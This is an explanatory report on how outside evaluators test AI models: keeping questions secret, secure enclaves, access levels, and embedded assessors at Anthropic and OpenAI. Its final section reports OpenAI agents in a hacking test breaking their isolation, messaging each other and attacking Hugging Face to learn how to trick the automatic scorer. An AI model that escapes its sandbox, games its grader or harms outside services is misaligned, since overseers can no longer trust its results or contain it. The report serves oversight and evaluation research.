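When evaluators share a set of questions, the first to send them to a developer may use them up for anyone who tests that developer's next model. By default, Scale AI's leaderboards include a model only if its developer is seeing the prompts for the first time. Scale AI may make exceptions for major launches if it thinks the risk of overfitting is low. The rule is easy to apply, but the exceptions apply when a developer has the most to gain from a high score.

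Several evaluators can safely put the same questions to one snapshot of a model if they all finish before the developer changes it. None of them should tell the developer about failures until everyone has finished, unless a fault is urgent. They should record their own scores before seeing anyone else's, so that a surprising first result doesn't influence how the others mark.

Confidentiality makes the order of testing hard to organise. METR (2026) limits information about unreleased models, including the developer's name and the testing schedule, to the researchers directly involved. Another evaluator with the same questions might therefore not know that the developer had already received them. The keeper of the questions could check its record of which companies have received them and warn the other evaluators. The warning would reveal that someone had tested one of the developer's models,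 so the developer would have to agree to it first.

Even if the questions stay secret, each additional test on them raises the risk of a chance finding. Thompson and colleagues describe a researcher who runs two tests on one dataset and gets p-values of 0.001 and 0.04. After correcting for two tests, the researcher accepts only the first result. If two researchers each run one of the tests without a correction, they accept both results, although the data are the same. Thompson and colleagues point out that if the correction ignored tests run by other people or at other times, people could avoid it by dividing up the work or waiting a while.

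*Online multiple hypothesis testing* notes that independent researchers come to biomedical databases at different times and that nobody knows how many tests there will be. *Sharing clinical trial data on patient level* describes a scheme in which the database's keeper maintains the order of tests and gives each study its own error limit. In return, users add data or contribute its equivalent in money. An AI evaluator could similarly replace each question it sends to a developer.

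Such rules put later evaluators at a disadvantage. If each test uses half of the remaining risk from a total of 5%, the tenth evaluator can use only about 0.005%. Thompson and colleagues propose a less strict rule, "α-debt", which divides 5% by the number of tests so far and would give the tenth evaluator 0.5%. But the combined risk grows with each test, with an upper limit of about 15% after ten. The keeper should therefore schedule the most important safety question early, when the evaluator can still detect a modest effect.

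Evaluators can reduce the number of tests on the secret set by exploring on open questions first. *Reducing the probability of false positive research findings by pre-publication validation* (Daumer, Held and colleagues, 2008) describes a multiple sclerosis research centre that split its database in two. Researchers looked for patterns in one part and used the other to confirm selected findings before publication. AI evaluators could likewise explore on a shared open set and ask the keeper for secret questions only when they have a specific finding to confirm.

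## Testing a closed model without showing its developer the questions

Each time an evaluator sends questions to the developer of a closed model, it has fewer secret questions left, however well it has guarded them. The developer, meanwhile, doesn't want to hand over the model's weights. Engineers have recently tried putting the questions and the weights together in a sealed environment meant to hide each side's material from the other.

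### What each side wants to hide

Bucknall and colleagues call this conflict a mutual privacy problem and define it with sets. M is the model's owner and E is the evaluator. Each has a private set, P_M or P_E, of things it wants to keep from the other. Each also has a required set, R_M or R_E, of things it may need from the other for the test. There is a mutual privacy problem when neither of these overlaps is empty:

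P_M ∩ R_E ≠ ∅ and P_E ∩ R_M ≠ ∅

The evaluator and the developer each need something that the other wants to hide. This can be a fact, access to a model or dataset, or an assurance.

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a model could help someone attack a power grid. The evaluator needs a version without safety filters, which the developer doesn't want outsiders to have. The developer needs to know that the evaluator is running only the agreed test. The obvious way to check is to read the prompts, but the evaluator wants to hide them from the developer.

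Bucknall and colleagues point out that the developer may not need the questions. It wants assurance that the evaluator is keeping to the agreement, and reading the prompts is one way to get it. If the developer could get that assurance without reading the prompts, the second overlap would disappear.

Evaluators may also want to hide how they score a test. If a developer knew that the evaluator would count only the dangerous messages a filter catches, it could make the filter block nearly everything. Bucknall and colleagues compare this with the Volkswagen emissions scandal. Software in some of the company's cars recognised the official test from signs such as the steering wheel's position, and weakened the emission controls the rest of the time. An AI developer wouldn't need such software, because it usually knows when a test is happening and controls the model throughout.

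Some people think developers should see more of an evaluator's work. After METR, then called ARC, tested one of Anthropic's models, Anthropic said it could have helped METR find more worrying behaviour if it had known more about METR's method. Bucknall and colleagues answer that, instead of seeing the evaluator's method, the developer could give the evaluator more information about the model. The evaluator might waste time rediscovering what the developer already knows, but it would stay more independent. Because the public can't inspect a secret test, they also suggest that an official body accredit evaluators.

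### What each side has to trust

The table compares five ways to run secret questions on a closed model.

| Arrangement | What the evaluator must trust | What the developer must trust |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary API | The developer not to keep or use the questions | Very little, since it can watch every prompt |
| API with no-retention terms | The developer to follow terms that outsiders can't check | The evaluator not to misuse the model, since there are no logs to review |
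| Trusted intermediary | The intermediary to guard the questions and run the test properly | The intermediary to guard the weights |
| Handing over the weights | The developer to supply the same model that it sells | The evaluator to guard the weights |
| Secure enclave | The chip maker, the host and the software inside | The chip maker, the host and the software inside |

Developers have a safety reason to dislike no-retention terms. *Auditor in a box*, a July 2026 post on tools for third-party audits, explains that without stored logs a developer can check for misuse only one query at a time. It therefore can't detect several innocent-looking questions that are dangerous together, or a jailbreak that someone builds up over a conversation. For this reason, developers prefer to offer these terms only to customers they trust. Evaluators of dangerous abilities are difficult to accommodate because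 a thorough test can look just like misuse.

The post proposes a compromise in which the developer keeps the logs but encrypts them with a key that only an enclave holds. The two sides agree in advance what the developer may ask about the logs, such as whether any prompt is a request for help making a weapon. The enclave reads the logs and releases only the answer, which can be just yes or no. This would give the developer some assurance without showing it the questions. But unless the model also runs in an enclave, the developer's servers handle each prompt before encrypting it, so the evaluator still has to trust the developer not to keep another copy.

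Evaluators can sometimes catch a breach by planting a secret. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes how the security researcher HD Moore put fake secrets into prompts to AI providers and watched for anyone who used them. OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' prompts to many providers, then disconnected three of them. An evaluator could likewise put a fake password into a test question. If nobody tries the password, though, that proves little, because the developer could still have trained on the question.

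Giving the evaluator the model's weights protects the questions best, but developers rarely agree to it. Trask and colleagues know of no external evaluator that has received a frontier model's unencrypted weights to protect a benchmark. Evaluators who do get weights tend to have close ties to the developer, for example as its employees.

Cryptography could in principle keep both the questions and the model private on ordinary computers. In secure multi-party computation, which Andrew Yao introduced in 1982, several parties compute a result from their private data without showing it to each other. But the method can require an impractical amount of extra computing and communication. Researchers have also proposed audits based on zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. Bucknall and colleagues found that these proposals protect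 only the developer's secrets and assume that the developer can see the whole audit.

### NIST's blind evaluation programme

A neutral intermediary can see both the developer's and the tester's material and tell each only what it needs to know. Bucknall and colleagues expect developers to resist this because they would lose some control over the test. NIST (2026) has offered to act as the intermediary in its AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), launched in July 2026.

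Anyone can take part in AITE by giving NIST either a dataset or a model. "Data providers" submit a dataset that others can't access, along with a task to perform on it. "Model providers" submit models, which NIST tests on the hidden data in its own sealed-off environment, so neither side has to show the other what it submitted. The data provider learns how leading models handle its problem, and the model provider learns how its model compares with others.

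NIST promises in its *FAQs* to protect the data and models as "controlled unclassified information", a US government category for sensitive but unclassified material. According to the programme's road map, one aim for the finished version is security good enough for operational data in that category, so this protection may still be under development.

AITE is still small. NIST's *AITE Overview* lists three tests, all of which involve images:

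- reading measurements from quantum dots, tiny semiconductor devices that can trap single electrons (641 trials)
- checking variants in human genomes (10,000 trials)
- recognising public safety emergencies (3,000 trials)

NIST launched the programme with results from one open-source example model, so the launch couldn't show whether a company would trust a government agency with its most valuable weights. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* gives August 2026 as the start of the evaluation period.

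NIST warns that a model's results on these few tasks may not carry over to new data. It also publishes every score with the submitter's name, so the limits on reusing a test set would apply to a developer that submitted successive versions.

### How an enclave keeps data private

Chip makers designed enclaves for customers who rent computers from a company they don't fully trust. The company could read the customer's data, or run a different program from the one the customer asked for and send back false results. Trask and colleagues explain how an enclave protects against both.

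The protection starts in the factory, where the chip maker burns secret numbers into each chip. The chip uses these numbers to derive a private key for signing messages and a matching public key that anyone can use to check the signatures. The chip maker publishes certificates that say which public keys belong to genuine chips. If the secret numbers leak, or the chip maker mishandles the keys behind its certificates, none of the later checks can be trusted.

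When an enclave starts, the chip creates a separate, temporary key and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory. The chip destroys this key when the enclave stops. Software inside the enclave encrypts anything it writes to disk. A technician who took the machine apart would therefore find only encrypted data.

Attestation lets outsiders check what software is running inside the enclave. Starting with the firmware, each layer of software computes a hash of the next layer before starting it, up to the application. The enclave puts these hashes into a report, which the chip signs. The evaluator compares the hashes with those of the software it has agreed to, and sends its questions only if they all match. The evaluator also supplies a fresh random number for the report, so that nobody can pass off an old report as a new one. The report contains a public key that the enclave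 has just created, which lets the evaluator open an encrypted connection to that enclave and no other.

A matching hash shows that the software is what both sides agreed to, but they still need to know that it is safe. For example, an operating system that allows remote login would let an administrator change the program after the check. Trask and colleagues therefore want the software to have no remote login or other way in or out, and almost all of it to be open source. They also want reproducible builds, so that anyone can turn the public source code into an identical program with the same hash. If the host had swapped in a different program, a single honest person who rebuilt the real one could expose the swap. The chip's lowest-level software is closed, so both sides have to trust the chip maker for that part.

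With all this in place, the host can't read the data or fake the result without the chip maker's help. But hardware flaws can still undermine the protection. Attackers have sometimes extracted secrets from enclaves through side channels, indirect signs such as how long a calculation takes.

### When both sides bring secret code

An AI test needs an enclave that protects two parties from each other. Yao's original example was two millionaires who want to know which of them is richer without revealing their bank balances. They could agree on a short open-source program that takes both balances, names the richer person and deletes everything. Each would check the enclave's hash before sending their balance.

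The millionaires can read the whole program, but a developer and an evaluator may not want to show each other all of their code. The developer's code for running the model may contain trade secrets, and the evaluator's code may reveal how it marks answers. If they can't read each other's code, neither can be sure that the other's code won't leak their secrets.

Trask and colleagues solve this by restricting which operations the hidden code can use. Even a very secret program is built from small operations, such as adding two lists of numbers, that come from public software libraries and reveal no secrets. The developer can hide the lines that show how it combines them, as long as those lines use only operations from an agreed list, which a program called syft-restrict checks. No operation on the list can send data over a network or put it anywhere it could leave the enclave from. The evaluator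 then can't tell what the hidden lines compute, but it knows they can't send its questions out. The evaluator can hide parts of its own code in the same way.

The test results leave the enclave, so each side has to consider what information they could leak. *Auditor in a box* recommends a strict limit on the size of the output. If the evaluator receives only a pass or fail for each of 300 questions, the output holds at most 300 bits, far too few to contain a model's weights. Evaluators who want to mark the answers themselves need the full replies, which hold much more data. The developer would then have to check more carefully that the output contains only replies.

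### A test from start to finish

OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, has written a program called PySyft to manage this process. A test has seven steps:

1. The developer prepares the weights and the code that runs the model. The evaluator prepares the questions and any code for analysing the answers.
2. One side rents an enclave from a cloud company. Whoever does this gains only one extra power, which is to switch the enclave off.
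3. Each side asks the enclave for an attestation report and checks it.
4. If the two programs have to fit together closely, each side can upload a mock version of its model or question set, with the right format but invented contents. The other side uses it to write and try out its code. They can skip this step if the model has a standard interface.
5. Each side uploads its real material and its code, with any redactions, over an encrypted connection.
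6. Each side reads the other's code, checks that the redacted lines use only permitted operations, and approves the code or refuses.
7. Once both have approved, the enclave runs the test and sends the result to one or both sides, as they agreed beforehand. The enclave then shuts down.

The approval step gives the developer some of the assurance it would otherwise get from reading the prompts. For example, the developer can confirm that the program asks 300 questions and then stops, but not that the questions are the ones the evaluator described.

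### The 2024 and 2026 trials

*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a 2024 trial by OpenMined with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (then called the AI Safety Institute). GPT-2, an old open model, stood in for Anthropic's models, and five rows from CAMEL-bio, a public biology dataset, stood in for the institute's confidential questions, so neither side risked any real secrets. The enclave ran on Microsoft's cloud.

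With everyone on a call, the whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Transferring the files, running the test and returning the results took only 1 minute and 11 seconds, and agreeing on what to run took most of the rest. The researcher running the test could see the model's full architecture, which the developer of a closed model would want to hide. The trial showed that two organisations could follow the procedure, but not that they would trust it with anything valuable.

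In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues also built a prototype that runs safety benchmarks in an enclave when the developer and the auditor don't trust each other. They wanted users, too, to be able to verify that the model they are talking to complies with the rules.

Two trials in 2026 tested a closed model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, with secret prompts. AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing, ran the first, using prompts from AILuminate's reserve that no model had ever processed. These prompts covered topics such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran the second with its own private prompts, written to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, Google DeepMind could see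 neither the prompts nor the replies, and the evaluators could not see the model's weights.

AVERI encrypted its prompts, decrypted the replies and had its own staff mark them. Neither the paper nor the announcements gave any safety scores. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that AVERI gave Google a confidential report, qualitative apart from a small set of figures. The public therefore learned that the method can run on a commercial model, but nothing about how safe that model is. Anyone repeating the test would also need to ask AVERI which release of AILuminate it used, because the paper gives the version as 1.0 in one place and 1.4 in another.

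MINT Research also reports that AVERI took no payment for the work. AVERI refuses cash from frontier AI companies but accepts free use of their models, including Google DeepMind's.

### How much AVERI still had to trust Google

Google DeepMind's announcement, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026), states that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts." The technical paper supports a weaker claim, because the trial fell short of the full design in three ways.

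First, AVERI could not inspect all the code, because Gemini runs partly on Google's own software and the team decided that rebuilding it from open-source parts would take too much work. The code that AVERI could not inspect was also not limited to the list of permitted operations. The model has to read the prompts unencrypted inside the enclave, so AVERI had to trust that this code would not leak them or that the software around it would prevent a leak. AVERI knew about the problem and accepted it.

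Second, outsiders could not rebuild the enclave's operating system and get the same hash, because each build uses private signing keys that they don't have. Google does publish the source code and the expected hashes, and outsiders have validated the build process.

Third, Google's services signed and verified the attestation report. Google therefore owned the model, hosted the machine and vouched for the software on it. In the full design, a dishonest host would need the chip maker's help to cheat, but in this trial Google might have been able to deceive AVERI without outside help.

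Nothing suggests that it did. The setup also protects well against accidents, which are probably the more common danger, because prompts inside an enclave don't end up in the usual server logs. If the developer has a strong reason to cheat, the evaluator should rent the enclave from a different company and check the chip's signature itself.

An enclave also can't protect a prompt that leaks before it gets there. One of the three providers that OpenRouter disconnected apparently runs models only in enclaves, according to Miller. Customers can't rely on the enclave label alone, though the disconnection doesn't prove that anyone broke into an enclave.

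### Larger models and simpler agreements

Flash-Lite was the cheapest and fastest model in its family, and it fit on one NVIDIA H100 chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. Trask and colleagues expect frontier models to have trillions of weights. At one byte each, two trillion weights would fill 25 such chips, leaving no memory for running the model. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* describes newer systems that can link up to eight chips with encrypted connections and lose as little as 2% of their speed. The largest models would need several of these systems, a setup the 2026 trials did not test. The 2024 team warned that the timing of messages between chips in a large cluster could reveal secrets about the model.

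Trask and colleagues say that legal agreements and code review were the main bottleneck, even in the small trials. They put the computing slowdown at under 5%. They hope that checking an enclave will eventually be as easy as looking for the lock icon in a web browser.

For now, the method works only for invited evaluators, because the developer has to upload its model and approve the code. This could change if developers started running their ordinary services in enclaves. According to Miller, OpenAI said in November 2026 that it was testing such a service, known in the industry as private inference. An independent evaluator could then check the attestation and send its secret questions like any other customer. The evaluator would still have to decide whether to trust the developer's software inside the enclave.

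### Whether the questions can go back into the reserve

Reusing the prompts from AVERI's test could save MLCommons a lot of work. Whether it can reuse them should depend on whether Google learned anything from the test that could affect a later model. Trask and colleagues' definition rules out reuse in either case, because it limits the reserve to prompts that no model has ever processed.

If the enclave worked as intended, Google never saw the prompts, and they can still provide good evidence about its next model. The evaluator can't be certain that the prompts stayed secret, but a perfect score can still be strong evidence if a leak is unlikely. In the earlier example, a trusted contract left a 1% chance that the model had learned the answers, so a perfect score could favour the claim by at most a hundred to one. If an enclave reduced that chance to 0.1%, the limit would be a thousand to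 one. The 0.1% is an illustration, since nobody has measured how often enclaves leak.

If AVERI's report to Google quoted any prompts, or described them closely enough for Google to write similar ones, those prompts are no longer secret. A summary by type of hazard would reveal much less, though Google could still use it to work on the model's weakest areas.

The safest course is to keep prompts already used in an enclave separate from the untouched reserve and from prompts sent through an ordinary API. When Google releases a new model, an evaluator could test it in an enclave on these old prompts and on untouched prompts about the same hazards. A clearly better result on the old prompts would suggest a leak. With 300 prompts in each group and scores near 80%, the gap would have to be about 6.5 points to be unlikely to arise by chance. Without such a gap, the evaluator can keep using the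 old prompts for routine tests and save the untouched ones for disputes.

### What an enclave does not prevent

An enclave stops the developer from seeing the questions during one test, but it can't undo an earlier leak. If a supplier used a commercial chatbot to help write the prompts, or an evaluator had tried them through an API, a developer may have received them before the enclave was used.

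The developer can still adapt to the scores, for example by testing many versions and releasing the best one. But both sides must approve every run in advance, so the evaluator can refuse to test more than an agreed number of versions. It can also arrange to be the only side that receives the results, and tell the developer only whether the model passed.

Questions that are badly written, too easy or wrongly marked are just as bad inside an enclave.

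Some tests can't run entirely inside a sealed enclave. An AI agent that searches the web, for example, has to send text outside. The model in the enclave may also lack the filters, tools and instructions that the real product adds. An evaluator could check for such differences by sending some public prompts to both the enclave and the ordinary API and comparing the replies.

Trask and colleagues speculate that enclaves could make it safer to test models with advanced hacking skills, because if a model tampered with its own weights or the software containing it, the hash would stop matching and the machine would halt. But NVIDIA describes attestation as typically a one-time check at startup, before any secrets are loaded. To catch tampering during a test, the enclave would have to keep checking its software while the model runs.

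Finally, the developer chooses which weights to upload, so it could still release a different version from the one tested. *AViD Workshop 2026*, an account of a meeting on AI verification, describes proving which version of a model is running as technically feasible and commercially useful. For example, the enclave could publish a hash of the weights it received. If the developer's public service also ran in an enclave and published its hash, anyone could compare the two without learning anything about the weights.

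## How much access an independent evaluation needs

An enclave can hide an evaluator's questions, but it does not determine how much of the model the evaluator should see. The model's replies alone are enough to check some claims but almost useless for checking others. An evaluator has enough access to check a claim when, if the claim were false, they would probably find out.

| Claim | Access that could show it is false |
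|---|---|
| The public chatbot refuses requests for help with weapons | Replies from the product as sold, and enough queries to catch rare failures |
| The model could not help a novice make a weapon | A version without safeguards, and time to try different prompts and tools |
| The model does not behave better because it recognises a test | The model's unedited reasoning and its internal calculations |
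| The company would notice if its own AI agents misbehaved | Logs, monitoring software and private conversations with staff |

### The parts of access

Depth is how far into the model the evaluator can see. A language model generates text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each step it computes a probability for every possible next token. An evaluator may see only the finished reply, or also these probabilities. Deeper access includes the activations, which are the numbers the network's layers compute while processing a particular text. An evaluator who has the model's weights can compute all of this without the developer's help.

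Which version of a model the evaluator can test matters as much as the depth of access. If a public chatbot refuses to explain how to grow a pathogen, the evaluator can't tell whether the model is unable to answer or its safeguards are blocking the answer. In June 2026, OpenAI therefore gave METR both the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol and a "railfree" version, and let METR read the model's raw reasoning.

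Some claims are about the company, and questioning the model can't test them. To check those, evaluators need documents and logs, such as internal test results or records of what the company's own agents have done. Evaluators also need enough queries. Charnock and Casper warn that rate limits on public models may prevent outsiders from getting statistically significant results. Evaluators also need time to fix a broken test or to write a new one when the first results are strange.

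Finally, evaluators need the freedom to publish, because otherwise the public has no more evidence than before. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post about its work on GPT-5.6 Sol, as METR disclosed at the top of the post (METR, 2026).

### Three levels and the EU's "appropriate" access

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires the companies that sign it to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access. It allows three standards for this: "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" methods. Charnock and Casper propose an access level for each standard, with each level including everything in the one before.

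| Level and matching standard | Access to the model | Information | Working days |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, best practice | Replies, raw reasoning, versions without safeguards, filters on or off | System prompt, sensitive topics in the training data, how well the safeguards perform, brief statements about internal tests | At least 20 |
| AL2, state of the art | Token probabilities, control over sampling, further training on the evaluator's own data | How the company ran its internal tests, sampling settings | At least 20 |
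| AL3, more innovative | Activations, further training with any objective, direct access to the filters | Detailed contents of the training data, full internal test reports | More than 20 |

They suggest AL1 for minor updates, AL2 for models much more capable than their predecessors, and AL3 when the decision to release a model depends on the result. They think companies could offer AL2 today, but they knew of no outside evaluator that had tried AL3's deepest access on a closed model.

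Charnock and Casper acknowledge that this is one reading of a vague text. For example, the Code asks for versions with the fewest safeguards when outsiders monitor a model after its release, and they infer that evaluators should get the same before release. The Code itself gives the figure of 20 working days and treats it as enough for most evaluations. Evaluators have often had far less time. Outside evaluators had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and SecureBio had four days with Astra, a fifth of the minimum.

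The levels also leave gaps. Charnock and Casper describe AL1 as too short for designing new tests, but AL2 has the same minimum time. None of the levels specifies a number of queries or includes a right to publish, and a company could provide full AL3 access while reading every question the evaluator asked.

### What token probabilities save

Charnock and Casper suggest that token probabilities could partly make up for a short access window, because an evaluator who sees them needs fewer samples. Suppose an evaluator draws n questions at random and asks each one k times. The variance of the score, which determines its margin of error, is

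B/n + W/(nk)

B measures how much the model's probability of answering correctly varies across questions. W measures how much its answers to the same question vary at random. The W term disappears when the evaluator can read the probability of a correct answer directly from the token probabilities.

Suppose the model has a 90% chance of correctly answering each question in one half of a field and a 30% chance for each question in the other half. Then B, the variance between questions, is 0.09, and W, the average variance within a question, is 0.15. With 300 questions, each asked once, the margin of error is about 5.5 points. If the evaluator can see token probabilities, it drops to about 3.4 points. Without them, reaching that margin would take 800 questions, each asked once.

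Asking the same 300 questions many times would give nearly the same result as using token probabilities. It would cost more, but it would not use up any more questions, since the developer has already received those 300. Token probabilities therefore make repetition unnecessary, but they can't replace a varied set of questions, because only adding questions reduces the error that comes from which questions were chosen. An evaluator with ten questions would still have a margin of error of about 19 points, even knowing the model's exact chance of answering each one correctly.

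The method works best for multiple-choice questions. When a model writes pages of reasoning or a program, so many different texts can lead to a correct answer that the evaluator can't add up all their probabilities and has to go back to asking the question repeatedly.

### Trading access for queries and computing power

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured how far auditors can trade one resource for another. Their simulated auditor was a probe, a small neural network that learns to answer an audit question from labelled examples. They varied how much of the target model the probe could see, how many queries it got and how many adjustable weights it had. For each combination, they trained the probe 64 times with different random choices in the set-up and training.

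In the first experiment, on fairness, the probe had to estimate the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups of people. The researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers on synthetic data as targets. The probe had between 500 and 200,000 weights and used between 4 and 100 queries per estimate. Larger probes reduced the average error by 0.02 to 0.10. More queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10, provided the probe was fairly large. Deeper access to the model reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the gap is a difference between averages of the model's outputs, which anyone can observe.

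In the second task, the probe had to detect when a developer cheated by answering a query with the model's response to a different input. The researchers used 1,500 more small classifiers and up to 1,400 queries for each. They made the cheating hard to detect by choosing a similar input on which the model was about as confident but gave the opposite answer. They scored the probe by the chance that it would rate a random fake as more suspicious than a random honest answer, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A probe given only the yes-or-no predictions stayed at about 0.5, regardless of its size or the number of queries. Access to the model's raw score added 0.08 on average, the layer nearest the output 0.06 and the layer nearest the input 0.05. Using more than about 100 queries per model made little further difference.

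The third task was to detect lies by four open-weight language models from Mistral, Google, Meta and Alibaba, with 24 billion to 72 billion weights. The researchers used transcripts in which a model had judged whether a statement was true, sometimes under instructions to deceive. They withheld those instructions from the probe. The table shows the probe's average scores on the same scale as before.

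| What the probe could see | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| No hidden layers | about 0.73 | 0.90 |
| The hidden layer nearest the output | 0.92 | 0.98 |

A probe with access to one hidden layer did better with 100 transcripts than a probe without that access did with 3,000. Each further layer raised the score by 0.01 or less, and making the probe 25 times larger also added little. Probes using only the text scored 0.91 on Google's Gemma but 0.78 on Mistral's model, so an access rule that suits one model may be too strict or too lax for another.

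The probes did far worse on kinds of lies they had not been trained on, such as falsely denying knowledge to a user who states a harmful purpose. With the most data and the deepest access, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. Training on more transcripts of the original kind usually lowered scores on the new kinds slightly. Goyal and colleagues suspect that the probes had partly learned to recognise the effects of an instruction to lie.

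The contour charts, which show how the resources trade off, also somewhat overstate how well an auditor would do, because each point is the best of the 64 runs, picked by its score on the test data. A real auditor would get one run and would not know in advance whether it was a good one.

### When questions are scarce

In the lie-detection result, deeper access reduced the number of different statements used by a little under three-quarters. The training data had only about 315 different statements, and a random hundred transcripts would cover about 86 of them. The reduction in transcripts was larger, at thirtyfold, because each statement appeared in 6 to 12 of them.

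Those statements also trained the probe, and they didn't have to be secret. An evaluator who can see activations could train a probe on public questions and keep the secret ones to check whether the probe works. The secret questions would need to include many kinds of lies, because the probes did so badly on new kinds.

The queries in the fairness task were random sets of numbers, which an auditor can generate without limit. An evaluator who needs more queries like these should ask for a higher query limit, which is a small burden on the developer and reveals none of its secrets. Pressing for deeper access makes sense when each question takes an expert hours to write, or when more questions would not help at all, as in the cheating task.

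Charnock and Casper doubt that one kind of access can replace another, and give hidden backdoors as an example of something very hard to find from replies alone. The two papers conflict less than they seem to. Extra queries can make up for some lost depth of access, but only if the replies contain at least a weak signal. The yes-or-no predictions contain none, so extra queries would not help there.

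An evaluator with deeper access has to ask fewer questions, but each question it asks is exposed just as fully as it would be with less access.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the company started giving a team from METR access similar to an employee's. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* adds that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. The team has no access to customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may publicly question without revealing what they cover.

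Anthropic plans three tiers of evaluators. Those in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need approval to publish. SecureBio is in this tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in one of Anthropic's risk reports. Evaluators in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. METR is in the top tier, which has similar publication rights and much deeper access.

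Anthropic has several evaluators, including Accenture. But they have different jobs, so they don't check each other's results as a second test would. The arrangement also doesn't obviously protect secret questions, because METR's staff use Anthropic's hardware.

OpenAI named four embedded assessors on November 16 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks. Apollo Research will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it. METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Transluce will review OpenAI's own alignment tests during a six-week pilot, according to Transluce's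 *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

Apollo has six people and four months. The blogger thezvi quotes its terms with OpenAI in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI may redact confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

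In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee-like access", but critics say the company has not delivered it. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale objects that only two of the assessors seem free to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work, that assessors can ask to speak to staff who are not on the approved list, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors. In *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI, points to a footnote in which OpenAI concedes that METR's assessment will be narrower than METR had proposed.

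Apollo and METR will both study alignment and monitoring at OpenAI, so each may catch some of the other's mistakes. This is closer to a second evaluation than anything in Anthropic's programme, though the two teams have different questions and material. Secret questions seem no better protected at OpenAI than at Anthropic, because assessors work on OpenAI's premises.

Anthropic and OpenAI have both signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026. Anthropic says the signatories pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. According to ITPro, OpenAI says it committed to independent assessments of its safety controls. Under either description, a company could keep its pledge by using a single auditor who relies on the company's own tests, with no second evaluator and no secret questions.

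### The Evaluator Forum's conditions

More than a hundred researchers and leaders of organisations, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, have signed an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They want AI companies to accept five conditions:

1. Evaluators are independent, control what they write and take no payment that depends on their findings.
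2. Each company embeds several organisations with different expertise and lets them say publicly where they disagree.
3. Evaluators can publish their findings, methods and terms of access, after a time-limited redaction process that protects only critical interests such as security and privacy.
4. Companies can't retaliate against evaluators for unwelcome findings, and evaluators' funding is secure even if they report some.
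5. Evaluators get the same access as the company's senior risk assessors, except to customers' and other outsiders' sensitive data, and can talk to staff one to one.

The letter is a useful yardstick, even though some signatories run organisations, such as Transluce, that would gain work from its conditions. METR's arrangement at Anthropic comes close to meeting the conditions on access, except that the model's architecture is off limits. Apollo's terms at OpenAI are further from meeting the fifth condition, because Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who is not on the approved list.

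The second condition comes closest to providing for a second evaluator, but a company could meet it by giving each organisation a different risk to study. None of the five conditions requires companies to keep an evaluator's test questions secret from their own staff. An evaluator would have to negotiate that separately, for example by asking to run the questions in an enclave.

### The Hugging Face inquiry

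In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks, with tens of thousands of AI agents that it meant to keep isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and roughly 700 went on to attack Hugging Face. They seem to have done this mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it.

OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate the incident, two from METR and one from Redwood Research. Their report is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Goyal and colleagues call it the only external investigation.

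The three researchers and OpenAI agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did, why they did it, whether they hid their actions, how they worked together, and whether the test had contributed. OpenAI had asked for the last one. The agreement excluded whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour.

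The researchers had planned to spend two days at OpenAI, but the company invited them back twice, for six days in total. During the first two visits, they worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had picked with a keyword search. On the third visit they received 1,196, chosen by a simpler rule that caught nearly every agent on the main message board. They also learned that "PHASEONE", which they had taken for a stage of a group project, was the name of an agent. OpenAI raised their query limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute.

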